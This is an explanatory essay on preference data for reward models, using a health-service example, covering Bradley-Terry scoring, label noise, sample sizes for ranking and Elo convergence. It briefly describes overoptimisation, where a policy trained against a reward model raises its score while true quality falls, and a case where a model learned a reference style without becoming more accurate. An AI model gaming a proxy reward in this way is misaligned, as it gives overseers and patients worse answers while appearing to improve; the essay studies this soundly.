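# How much preference data a narrow-domain reward model needs

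## What is a reward model, and what would count as enough data?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, meant to track how good the response is. Developers build one when they can recognise a good answer but cannot write down a formula for it. They then use the score to choose among a language model's outputs or to train the language model towards outputs that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

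A reward model is trained on comparisons, also called preference pairs, each of which records a judgement that one of two responses to a prompt is better. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Almost any careful reader can compare responses from a general chatbot, but comparing those from a medical one may take a physician, and collecting 50,000 judgements from physicians is much harder than collecting 2,000.

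### From a patient's question to a trained model

Suppose a health service wants a language model to draft answers to patients' questions. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The model writes two drafts. Draft A says no, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding, and suggests paracetamol and a call to the clinic if the pain lasts. Draft B is warmer and better laid out, but says that an occasional tablet with food will do no harm. A physician reads both and marks A as better, which gives the service one comparison.

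The service repeats this for many questions. It then takes a pretrained language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with a small one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network until the drafts that physicians preferred tend to get the higher scores. Most of the reward model's information about English and drugs comes from pretraining, but the comparisons have to supply the standard for judging drafts.

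The scores have two common uses. In best-of-N, the language model writes N drafts for each question and the service keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model in many small steps so that it writes higher-scoring drafts. RLHF researchers call the language model the policy, and they also use the word for a language model combined with best-of-N.

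The number of comparisons can overstate how much data there is, because pairs from one ranking carry less information than the same number of pairs from separate prompts. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues asked each labeller to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 heavily overlapping pairs. When the team shuffled the pairs into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they grouped all the pairs from a prompt together in training.

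### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from "A is better than B" to a score, developers need an assumption about how scores produce judgements. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The model says that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

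Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If draft A scores 1 point above draft B, the predicted chance that a physician prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. The predicted chance is 50% for a gap of 0, 88% for a gap of 2, and 95% for a gap of 3. The margin of a pair is the gap between the two responses' true scores, and competent judges will often disagree on pairs with small margins.

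Training follows from the formula. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the same course, shows that minimising this loss is the same as maximising the probability that the model assigns to the labels. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, the loss is 0.31 if the physician chose A and 1.31 if the physician chose B. If 100 physicians judge the same pair and 73 choose A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 1, where it is 0.58. Widening the gap to 3 raises the average to 0.86, because the loss on the 27 dissenting labels grows so much. Minimising the loss therefore moves the gap towards the one that reproduces the real split of opinion. In practice a pair gets one label, or perhaps three, and the network has to estimate the split by pooling similar pairs.

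Adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, since the formula uses only the gap between scores. Because every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, one could even add a different constant for each prompt and fit the data equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point when it warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. If the ibuprofen answer scores 2.1 and an answer about a child's rash scores 0.4, the ibuprofen answer is not necessarily better. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it only compares drafts for the same question, as does PPO's choice among responses to one prompt. A rule such as "send anything above 1.5 without a nurse's review" is unsafe because it applies one threshold to scores from different prompts.

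A related limit is connectivity, or how well the compared pairs link the items or responses. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one score per response can represent all the preferences. A physician might prefer A to B because it is safer, B to C because it is more complete, and C to A because it is easier for a worried patient to follow. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, however many comparisons are collected. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) list such cyclic preferences among the model's known failures in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*.

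### Accuracy and gold reward

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs kept out of training in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%. The highest achievable accuracy is well below 100% because some labels are wrong. Label noise is the probability that a label marks the worse response as preferred.

In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians independently labelled each of 7,034 pairs of answers to health questions. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs, which implies about 70% agreement between any two of them. If every physician errs independently and equally often on every pair, the labelling error rate that fits is about 18%. A perfect reward model would then match a single physician's labels only 82% of the time, and even a majority vote of three would be wrong on roughly 9% of pairs. The assumption is crude,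 since errors are more common on pairs with small margins, but 18% is a reasonable working figure for the health service. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reports similar agreement of 74% to 77% among practising US physicians. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time on general prompts, so expertise does not seem to make labels much more consistent.

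A reward model's errors are measured against the gold reward, which is the true measure of the quality a team wants more of. Nobody can observe the gold reward directly for every response, so in experiments researchers often use a large reward model in its place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores labelled the data for smaller ones. In a real project, the team has to define the gold reward in words, and "whatever physicians prefer" may be the wrong definition.

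*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu et al., 2026) reports 26,804 blinded comparisons from more than 736 clinicians, who also rated answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The open model GPT-OSS 120B ranked first on preference, with a Bradley-Terry score of 0.82, while Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.53. Those scores imply that clinicians would prefer GPT-OSS's answer about 79% of the time. Yet 18.0% of GPT-OSS's harmlessness ratings were failures, compared with 6.8% of Llama's. The models did not all face the same mix of cases, so these results don't establish how the two compare, but they are a clear warning that preference and safety can diverge even when the judges are experts.

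The choice of expert judges also matters. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), consultants preferred an AI system's answer to a human-written reference in 36% of comparisons, while residents preferred the AI's answer in 67%. A reward model trained on the residents' labels would learn a different standard from one trained on the consultants'.

For the health service, we can define the gold reward as the average verdict of a panel of senior physicians. They check first whether an answer is safe and accurate, and only then whether a patient could understand and act on it. Draft B, the friendly one about ibuprofen, fails the first check.

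### The divergence budget and overoptimisation

The harder one optimises against a reward model, the more its mistakes matter. Researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under the new policy than under the old one. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues use the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.64 for the best of 4 drafts, 1.84 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

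A divergence budget limits the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. In PPO, developers usually impose it as a penalty. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the training objective as the average score minus a constant times this divergence, so a larger constant keeps the policy closer to the starting policy.

A budget is needed because of overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. If the health service's reward model scores a reassuring tone slightly too highly, the effect hardly shows among 4 drafts, because they differ more in substance than in tone. But the top-scoring draft out of 1,000 is likely to be very reassuring, whatever it says about ibuprofen. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward first rose and later declined under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

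### Three meanings of "enough"

"How many comparisons are enough?" has at least three answers, because people ask it about three different tasks.

**Ranking a fixed set.** The health service might have a dozen candidate language models and want to know which is best. Each model gets its own score, but any one score can be set to zero, so ranking n models means estimating n − 1 numbers. The comparisons must link every model to every other, directly or through a chain, or no overall ranking exists. The data are enough when the estimated order of these models is right, but they provide no information about a model outside the set.

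**Scoring new responses.** A reward model has to rank drafts that nobody has compared, for questions that nobody had asked when the physicians labelled the data, so there is no fixed set of items to finish comparing. Whether there is enough data depends on how complicated the physicians' standard is, how much of it the pretrained network already represents, and whether the labelled pairs cover the situations that will come up. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the classical theory for fixed items does not carry over directly, because one network must score every prompt and response.

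Elhassan and colleagues' data illustrate the gap between these two tasks. Their 26,804 comparisons are plenty for ranking 13 language models, since each model appears about 4,000 times. But the comparisons cover 9,236 different prompts, which leaves about three per prompt.

For **improving the policy**, the data are enough when best-of-N, or PPO within its divergence budget, produces answers with a higher gold reward than before. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) rightly treats this as a separate question from what reward the data teach. The amount of data needed depends on how hard the service will optimise. A rough reward model that reliably gives dangerous drafts low scores could be useful for picking one of 4 drafts but harmful after a long PPO run. High accuracy is not sufficient either, because Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly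 accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if it gives the likely responses very similar scores.

The three numbers can differ widely, and their order can vary. A small gain from best-of-4 may take fewer comparisons than accurately ranking all new responses, while a large gain from PPO may take many more. Anyone quoting a figure should say which task it is for.

### What "narrow" changes

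A narrow domain is a field with a restricted range of prompts and its own standard of quality. The restriction should help, because a reward model for patients' questions never has to judge poems or computer code. Work by Lyu and colleagues also suggests that the same rules of judgement recur across questions. Physicians revised a checklist for each of the 7,034 questions, and the team then reduced the checklists to 119 reusable principles, sorted by urgency, uncertainty, the reader's expertise and the type of task. Applying each principle, even one as short as "avoid harms", still takes a great deal of medical knowledge, so 119 doesn't measure how many facts are involved.

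Medicine can also be too broad to count as a narrow domain. Elhassan and colleagues' prompts span 76 specialties, and the share of answers that clinicians judged unsafe or inaccurate ranged from near zero in general surgery to 89.9% for reading heart tracings. A reward model that does well on average could still be useless in one of those areas.

Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of a human preference in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of an AI-generated one at under a cent. Lyu and colleagues paid for 632 physician-hours at $24 an hour, which comes to roughly five minutes and $2 per question. At $200 an hour, each question would cost about $18. Even with enough money, a project may not find enough qualified people.

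Expert labels are expensive, so projects turn to substitutes, each of which can teach the reward model the wrong standard. In Lyu and colleagues' data, ordinary users' labels matched physicians' labels only 60% to 64% of the time. Lambert describes AI labels as low in noise but high in bias, meaning that their errors are consistent. In an early test, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), language models agreed unevenly with experts in dietetics and mental health, though today's models are much stronger. Projects can also save money by using a textbook answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) describes how this can fail. The reference answers were shorter and more structured, and the trained model learned that style without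 becoming more medically accurate.

Lambert thinks a project generally doesn't need to train its own judge unless the task involves substantial private information that isn't on the public internet. A leading general model's training data already covers warfarin and ibuprofen. It may well not cover which symptoms this health service wants a nurse to handle, what its clinics can offer on a Sunday, or how cautious its senior physicians are about written advice. Physicians' comparisons are most likely to be worth paying for on these points.

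## How many comparisons does it take to rank a fixed set of items?

The number of comparisons needed depends mostly on how close the items are in quality and whether the ranking has to be exactly right.

### Two items

Suppose a randomly chosen physician prefers the better of two drafts with probability p > 1/2, and m physicians judge the drafts independently. How large must m be for the majority to pick the better draft 95% of the time?

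The number of votes for the better draft has mean mp and variance mp(1 − p). The majority is right when that number exceeds m/2. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time, so the mean has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above m/2. Setting m(p − ½) equal to 1.645 × √(mp(1 − p)) and solving for m gives

m = 2.71 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)².

If physicians prefer the better draft 75% of the time, the formula gives 8.1, or nine judgements after rounding up to an odd number. At 60% it gives 65, and at 55% about 270. The physicians' labels on health questions fit an error rate of roughly 18%, at which five judgements are enough.

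When p is near ½, p(1 − p) stays close to ¼, so the number of judgements, m, depends mainly on the denominator. Halving the distance between p and ½ roughly quadruples m. The same is true of halving a small margin, because under the Bradley-Terry model such a margin moves p away from ½ by about a quarter of the margin's size, which makes m about 10.8 divided by the square of the margin. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% only doubles each figure.

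Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019) prove in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* that the inverse-square growth in the number of comparisons holds even for procedures that stop as soon as the result looks clear. Not knowing in advance how close the items are adds another factor, which grows very slowly.

The calculation assumes independent judgements, so 65 judgements of the same pair by one physician do not count as judgements by 65 physicians. If most physicians are biased toward a reassuring tone, p is below one half for some pairs, and more votes make the wrong verdict more likely.

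### When do the scores exist?

Suppose the health service's shortlist grows to 20 candidate models, which form 190 pairs. With 100 models, there would be 4,950 pairs. Collecting 270 judgements on every pair would be impractical, but it is also unnecessary, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, we already know something about how A compares with C. The Bradley-Terry model uses this indirect evidence by fitting all the scores at once. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which finds the set of scores that makes the observed results most probable.

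That estimate doesn't always exist. The comparison graph, which links any two items that have been compared, has to be connected, meaning that a chain of links joins every item to every other. Even then, the estimate may not exist. If one item has won all its comparisons, raising its score always makes the data more probable, so its best-fitting score is infinite.

*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) gives the exact condition for the maximum likelihood estimate to exist, which Zermelo and later Lester Ford proved. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. A wide spread of quality makes this harder to satisfy, because weak items may never win. *Grouped Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model* (Yan, Xu and Yang, 2011) simulated about 100 items in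 a row of ten groups, comparing each item once with every other item in its own and adjacent groups. When the strongest item had a 91% chance of beating the weakest, the condition failed in about 5% of the simulations. At 97% it failed in 41%, and at 99% in 88%.

The usual way to keep every score finite is to penalize large scores, as Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021) do in their analysis in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*. The penalty then partly determines how far ahead an undefeated model is, which is harmless if the service only needs to identify the best model.

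A typical preference dataset would fail Ford's condition. If each prompt has two responses and one label, the comparison graph consists of thousands of isolated pairs. A reward model can learn from such data only because it generalizes between similar responses, so scoring unseen responses needs a different theory.

### Why a chain is worse than a well-mixed set of pairs

Two connected graphs with the same number of comparisons can give very different errors. The standard tool for telling them apart is the graph's Laplacian, a square table of numbers with a row and a column for each item. Write s(j, k) for the share of all comparisons that pit item j against item k. The Laplacian L has −s(j, k) in row j, column k, and on its diagonal the share of comparisons in which each item appears. For any list v of one number per item,

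vᵀLv = Σ s(j, k) × (v(j) − v(k))², summed over the pairs.

Let v be the errors in a set of estimated scores. The sum is large if the comparisons would reveal those errors and small if they would not. If every score has the same error, the sum is zero, so the smallest eigenvalue of L is always zero. The second-smallest, λ₂, is the least value the sum can take when the errors average zero and their squares add up to one. It therefore measures how clearly the comparisons reveal the pattern of errors that is hardest to detect, and it is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected.

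Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use λ₂ to bound the minimax error, which is the error of the best possible method on the scores that are hardest for it. With d items and n comparisons, the total squared error lies between

c₁ × d²/n and c₂ × d/(λ₂n),

where the constants depend on the noise and on the range of the scores. Because λ₂ can never exceed 2/(d − 1), the upper bound is at best of order d²/n, which matches the lower one. A graph is as good as any other, up to a constant factor, if its λ₂ is of order 1/d. Comparing all pairs equally achieves this, and so does comparing every item with one baseline.

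When the comparisons form a chain, with each item compared only to the next, λ₂ shrinks like 1/d³, and Shah and colleagues show that the error lies between d³/n and d⁴/n. With 20 models, the estimated distance from first to last is the sum of 19 steps, each with its own error and only a nineteenth of the comparisons. Errors that grow gradually along the chain barely show in any single comparison.

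When models are nearly equal in quality and there is plenty of data, the total squared error under the Bradley-Terry model is about 4/n times the sum of the reciprocals of the Laplacian's nonzero eigenvalues. Shah and colleagues prove a formula of this form for judges who state the size of each difference, and conjecture it for plain better-or-worse judgements. The table shows how many comparisons are needed to reduce the typical error of a score to 0.4 for 20 such models.

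| Which pairs the service compares | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| All 190 pairs equally | 225 |
| Every model with one baseline | 430 |
| Two groups of ten, joined by a single pair | 875 |
| A chain of neighbours | 1,580 |

The single baseline is simple to run, and it needs less than twice as many comparisons as comparing all pairs, provided the baseline is about as strong as the candidates. If all the candidates beat an old model nearly every time, the results do little to rank them against each other. The design with two groups can easily arise by accident, for instance when two hospitals each test their own ten models and have only one pair in common.

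A team that can't compare every pair should compare each item with a handful of others, chosen so that no large group of items is connected to the rest by only a few comparisons. Graph theorists call this pattern of connections an expander graph, and random pairing usually produces one. Shah and colleagues recommend expanders over comparing all pairs when comparisons are scarce.

Shah and colleagues find that the error grows with the number of items at the same rate whether judges compare pairs of items, give numerical ratings, or choose the best of a few. The error can still differ by a constant factor, so a team should ask whichever question its physicians answer most consistently.

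### Scores, exact order or the top few

If the total squared error for d items and n comparisons is of order d²/n, the average squared error per item is of order d/n. To keep that average fixed, the number of comparisons must therefore grow in proportion to the number of items. Ranking 40 models takes about twice as many comparisons as ranking 20, although there are about four times as many pairs.

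This proportionality assumes that the scores stay within a fixed range. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and requires accurate predictions of people's choices from any subset of the items. It proves that a team that fixes its pairs in advance needs at least on the order of d² log d comparisons, while one that picks each pair based on earlier results needs only on the order of d log d. In the hardest case it considers, the items come in couples, and each couple is far stronger than the one before. With 20 items, only the ten comparisons within couples are informative, but a team that fixes its pairs in advance without knowing the couples has to try all 190 pairs.

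Most shortlists are less extreme. Suppose that the 20 models are evenly spaced and that each beats the next one down 55% of the time. The margin between neighbours is then 0.2, and the top model beats the bottom one 98% of the time. Bringing the typical error down to 0.4 takes about 375 randomly paired comparisons, with each model appearing in 37 or 38 of them, compared with 225 when the models were nearly equal. More are needed because lopsided comparisons carry less information. The information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds but 0.02 when one side wins 98% of the time.

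An error of 0.4 is two steps in this ranking, so the average model would be placed one or two positions from its true rank. That is probably accurate enough for deciding which models to examine more closely. How many comparisons would it take to get the order exactly right?

Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and picking out one of them takes just over 61 bits of information. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so even a judge who never errs needs at least 62 comparisons. A judge who is right 75% of the time supplies at most 0.19 bits per comparison, which raises the minimum to about 325. At 55% accuracy, the minimum is about 8,400.

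These minimums treat every comparison as equally noisy, but in the evenly spaced example, distant models are easy to tell apart and neighbours are hard. Suppose the service already has the correct order and only wants to check the 19 neighbouring pairs by majority vote. For a 95% chance that all 19 verdicts are right, each can have an error rate of only about 0.27%. That takes about 770 judgements per pair, or 14,600 in all. **Finding the exact order takes about 40 times as many judgements as placing each model to within a step or two**, and the extra judgements go towards ordering models that physicians can barely tell apart.

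Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, explain why the last stretch is so different. They study roughly evenly spaced items and measure error as the number of pairs in the wrong order divided by the number of items. This error depends on the average number of comparisons per possible pair multiplied by the gap between neighbours. While this product is below about 1, the error falls only as the inverse of its square root, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the error. Above 1, neighbours become distinguishable and the error falls exponentially. With 375 comparisons and a gap of 0.2, the product is about 0.4, well within the slow range.

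Real items are seldom evenly spaced, and a single close pair can dominate the bill. Uriel Feige and others had shown in 1994 that, when every pair is at least a distance Δ from even odds, the worst case takes a number of comparisons proportional to d/Δ² × log(d/δ), where δ is the acceptable chance of a mistake. Ren and colleagues replace the common Δ with a separate one for each item, its distance from even odds against its closest rival. Under mild conditions the cost is then proportional to

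Σ 1/Δ(i)² × log(d/δ), summed over the items,

apart from the slow factor for not knowing the gaps. Take 20 models in which two rivals split their comparisons 51 to 49, while every other model's closest contest is 75 to 25. The two rivals contribute 10,000 each to the sum, and the other 18 models contribute 16 each. Nearly 99% of the effort goes into one pair. A team that chose its pairs as the results came in could settle everything else first and then decide whether that pair mattered.

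Often a team needs only the best few items. If the service wants the top five models, the gap that matters is between the fifth and the sixth. If every score is off by less than half that gap, the right five come out on top, even if their order is wrong. The largest error in any score therefore matters here, not the average error. Li and colleagues bound the largest error and find that it also grows as λ₂ shrinks. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) cites a proof by Chen and Suh that a method based on the Bradley-Terry model finds the top group with high probability once that group's scores are far enough from the rest. If the fifth and sixth models are almost tied, the service can take six and avoid the expense of separating them.

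Most of the results above on scores and rankings assume the Bradley-Terry model or a close relative. The exceptions are the 1994 result and the bound by Ren and colleagues, which assume only a consistent order in which the better item of each pair wins more than half the time. Makur and Singh (2024) show in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* that a modest departure from the model can make the Bradley-Terry ranking differ from a ranking by average win rate, and that the departure needed shrinks as the number of items grows. They also give a test of fit that needs only a fixed number of comparisons per pair, so a team can check the assumption on data it already has. If the Bradley-Terry and win-rate rankings disagree near the top, the team should look at the head-to-head results before trusting either.

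### Evidence from marking school work

Education researchers have used this kind of exercise for years and call it comparative judgement. Teachers see two essays at a time and say which is better, rather than marking each against a list of criteria, and the Bradley-Terry model is used to turn their judgements into scores. Physicians do something fairly similar when they compare answers.

The usual measure of success is scale separation reliability (SSR). Write SD² for the variance of the estimated scores and MSE for the average of their squared standard errors. Then

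SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD².

It estimates the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the scripts. A value of 0.70 means that noise accounts for 30% of the variation.

*Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) summarises a 2019 meta-analysis by Verhavert and colleagues of 49 sets of comparative judgement data from education. The sets had 6 to 1,089 scripts (average 84), 4 to 127 judges (average 29) and 54 to 9,038 comparisons (average 817). Of the study features that Kinnear and colleagues discuss, only the number of comparisons per script was significantly related to reliability. A reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per script, and 0.90 took 26 to 37.

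Those figures are appearances per script, and each judgement counts as an appearance for two scripts, so the number of judgements needed is half as large. A reliability of 0.70 takes 5 to 7 judgements per script, or 100 to 140 in total for 20 items. A reliability of 0.90 takes 13 to about 18 per script, or 260 to 370 in total.

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts similar results. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) uses a true-score variance of 1.59, taken from a set of student essays, as a realistic value. With that variance and random pairing, a script's squared standard error is roughly 6.5 divided by its number of appearances. Reliability then reaches 0.70 at about 10 appearances and 0.90 at about 37. This rough calculation agrees with the results from 49 real datasets, which is a good reason to trust the theory for planning.

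Recommendations still differ, partly because they have different goals. Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed 101 judging sessions, about a quarter of them from outside education, and advise at least 20 appearances per item (ten judgements per item) to reach an SSR of 0.8. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* used simulations of 20 to 100 items to find when the reliability estimate itself becomes accurate, and recommends 41 appearances per item. For 20 items, these recommendations work out to 200 and 410 judgements.

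Kinnear and colleagues set their threshold at 0.8 because SSR can overstate reliability. They checked SSR by randomly splitting the judges into two halves, scoring the items from each half's judgements, and correlating the two sets of scores. In one session with nine novice judges, the SSR was 0.76 but the correlation between halves was only 0.26. The SSR formula treats the judgements as independent, so SSR can fail to reflect disagreements between particular judges. This is a danger for a medical project that gets thousands of labels from a few physicians. SSR also tends to be too high when software chooses pairs according to earlier results. Among sessions with fewer than 52 appearances per item, it averaged 0.92 with such software and 0.85 without.

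Collecting more judgements does not always make a ranking reliable either. In three of the sessions, members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas. Each item appeared more than 100 times, yet SSR stayed below 0.8. At that number of appearances the squared standard error is only about 0.04, so the scores' standard deviation must have been below about 0.45. People's differing tastes largely cancelled out, leaving the products nearly tied on average. Physicians who disagree about how cautious an answer should be could produce the same near-tie between two good models. Separating near-ties takes many comparisons, so it would be less work to settle the disagreement first.

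## How fast do Elo-style ratings converge?

An Elo rating system estimates Bradley-Terry scores one comparison at a time. Arpad Elo devised it for chess, and researchers later used it to rank language models from people's votes. A popular rule of thumb is that an Elo rating becomes accurate after about 30 games. We need to know where that figure comes from to judge whether it could apply to a reward model.

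### The update

Before A plays B, the system uses their ratings to predict A's chance of winning:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After the game, write S = 1 if A won and S = 0 if A lost. Then

new R_A = R_A + K × (S − E),

and B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. With K = 20, beating an equal opponent earns 10 points. A favourite with a 400-point lead has a 91% chance of winning, and so gains only 1.8 points for a win but loses 18.2 for a defeat.

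The prediction is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. It can be written as E = σ(z), where z = (R_A − R_B)/s and s = 400/ln 10, so about 174 Elo points equal 1 point on the scale used so far. The log-likelihood of the result is log σ(z) if A wins and log(1 − σ(z)) if A loses. Its derivative with respect to z is 1 − σ(z) for a win and −σ(z) for a loss, both of which equal S − E. The Elo update therefore moves the two ratings in the direction that most quickly makes the observed result more probable. This is a step of gradient ascent whose size is set by K, and it is called stochastic because it uses one random game instead of the whole record.

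*New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that the match is exact only for the logistic function. Elo's original formula used the normal curve, for which the match is approximate but close.

### Speed against noise

Suppose A's rating is wrong by e points, and A's opponents are about as strong as A and have ratings that are right on average. The logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 near even odds, so the prediction E is off by about e/(4s). An average game then corrects the rating by K × e/(4s), which is a fraction K/(4s) of the error. The expected error shrinks exponentially, with a time constant of

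τ = 4s/K games.

After τ games 37% of the original error remains on average, after 2τ games 14%, and after 3τ games 5%.

Each game also adds luck. Between equal players S has a variance of 1/4, so each update adds K²/4 to the variance of the rating. The corrections work against this: shrinking errors by a fraction K/(4s) shrinks their variance v by about twice that fraction. The two effects balance when K²/4 = v × K/(2s), which gives

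v = Ks/2.

Doubling K halves the convergence time τ and doubles the remaining variance v. Their product is always 2s², so no choice of K improves both.

For K = 20, the time constant τ is about 35 games, so expected ratings converge in 70 to 105 games (2τ to 3τ). The remaining standard deviation is about 42 points. Szczecinski derives the same formulas and reports a simulation with 30 players and an average K of 20, in which the variance was 1,762, compared with a predicted 1,740.

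| K | Time constant (games) | Games to converge, to the nearest 5 | Remaining standard deviation (points) | Gap for 84% confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 | 140–210 | 29 | 42 |
| 20 | 35 | 70–105 | 42 | 59 |
| 40 | 17 | 35–50 | 59 | 83 |
| 60 | 12 | 25–35 | 72 | 102 |

The last column follows Szczecinski's rule of thumb for deciding who is better. The difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of √(Ks), and when the gap is that large, the higher-rated player has about an 84% probability of really being stronger. (Szczecinski's formulas give 59 points for K = 20 and 23 to 35 games for K = 60; the 90 points and 35 to 50 games in the text are slips.) A 59-point gap gives the higher-rated player a 58% chance of winning. With K fixed at 20, more games do not reduce the gap needed. In FIDE's March 2026 list, neighbours among the top 20 players were less than 20 points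 apart.

Zanco, Szczecinski and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic analysis of the Elo rating algorithm in round-robin tournaments*, object that people accept the 30-game rule at face value. With K = 20, about 42% of the original error would remain after 30 games, and uneven opponents slow convergence further. The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), so if A beats every opponent 90% of the time, the time constant rises from 35 games to about 97. Zanco and colleagues tested their formulas on ten seasons of Italian volleyball, in which each team played 22 to 28 games. With a step equivalent to K = 17, the ratings had not converged by the end of a season, but they did converge with a step almost nine times as large. Szczecinski likewise found that the ratings of most national teams in FIFA's men's football ranking had not converged after six years of matches.

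### Averaging, and the schedule of matches

A rating with a fixed K never settles on a single value. Cortez and Tossounian (2026), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, prove that the ratings approach a stationary distribution exponentially fast. That distribution is usually centred slightly away from the true skills, and the average error shrinks in proportion to √K, as the variance formula suggests.

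Averaging each player's rating over time removes much of the fluctuation. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, study such averages after discarding an initial stretch of games. A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present one, which is true of Elo ratings if chance decides who plays whom. With n players, t matches and a K suited to t, they show that the average squared error per player is, with high probability, at most of order

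(log n)² / (λn × λt).

Here λ is the spectral gap of the match schedule, calculated from the probability that each pair meets. It is the same measure of connectivity as λ₂ in the ranking of a fixed set.

When λ is of order 1/n, which happens when every pair is equally likely to meet or the matches follow an expander graph, the bound becomes n(log n)²/t. The number of games each player needs for a given accuracy then grows only as (log n)², so going from 100 players to 10,000 multiplies it by four. The result also requires that games follow the Bradley-Terry model and that true skills stay within a fixed range, because the bound grows exponentially with that range. The analysis caps the ratings at the same range, which real systems seldom do.

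A bad schedule can make convergence much slower. Suppose two leagues have 20 players each, everyone can play everyone in their own league, and only one pair can play across leagues. If all 381 pairings are equally likely, only one match in 381 links the leagues, and the time scale 1/λ grows as n³. The best schedule plays the linking match far more often, so 1/λ grows only as n. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti simulated these two leagues, and the ratings converged much faster under the better schedule.

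### Fitting all the comparisons at once

Elo suits chess federations because their players improve and decline. A team ranking language models usually has the full record of comparisons, and the models don't change. In that case, it should fit all the Bradley-Terry scores together. Among near-equal competitors with g games each, the fitted scores have a standard deviation of about 347/√g Elo points, which is 42 points after 70 games and 11 after 1,000. With K = 20, the standard deviation of Elo ratings stays at about 42 points even as more games are played.

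The earlier ranking of 20 near-equal models allowed a typical error of 0.4, or 69 Elo points. Fitting all the comparisons at once took 22 or 23 comparisons per model. Elo with K = 56 would settle at the same error, but only after 25 to 38 comparisons per model.

Elo's result also depends on the order of the matches. If one model beats another 55% of the time, the true gap is 35 points. With K = 20, the estimated gap fluctuates with a standard deviation of 59 points, and the worse model will be ahead about 28% of the time, however long the contest lasts. Counting wins over 1,000 matches would pick the wrong model in fewer than one in a thousand contests. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated contests like this and shuffled the same 1,000 results into different orders. When the models were close, a single order could reverse the ranking, especially with a large K.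 The ratings became stable only when averaged over at least 100 orders.

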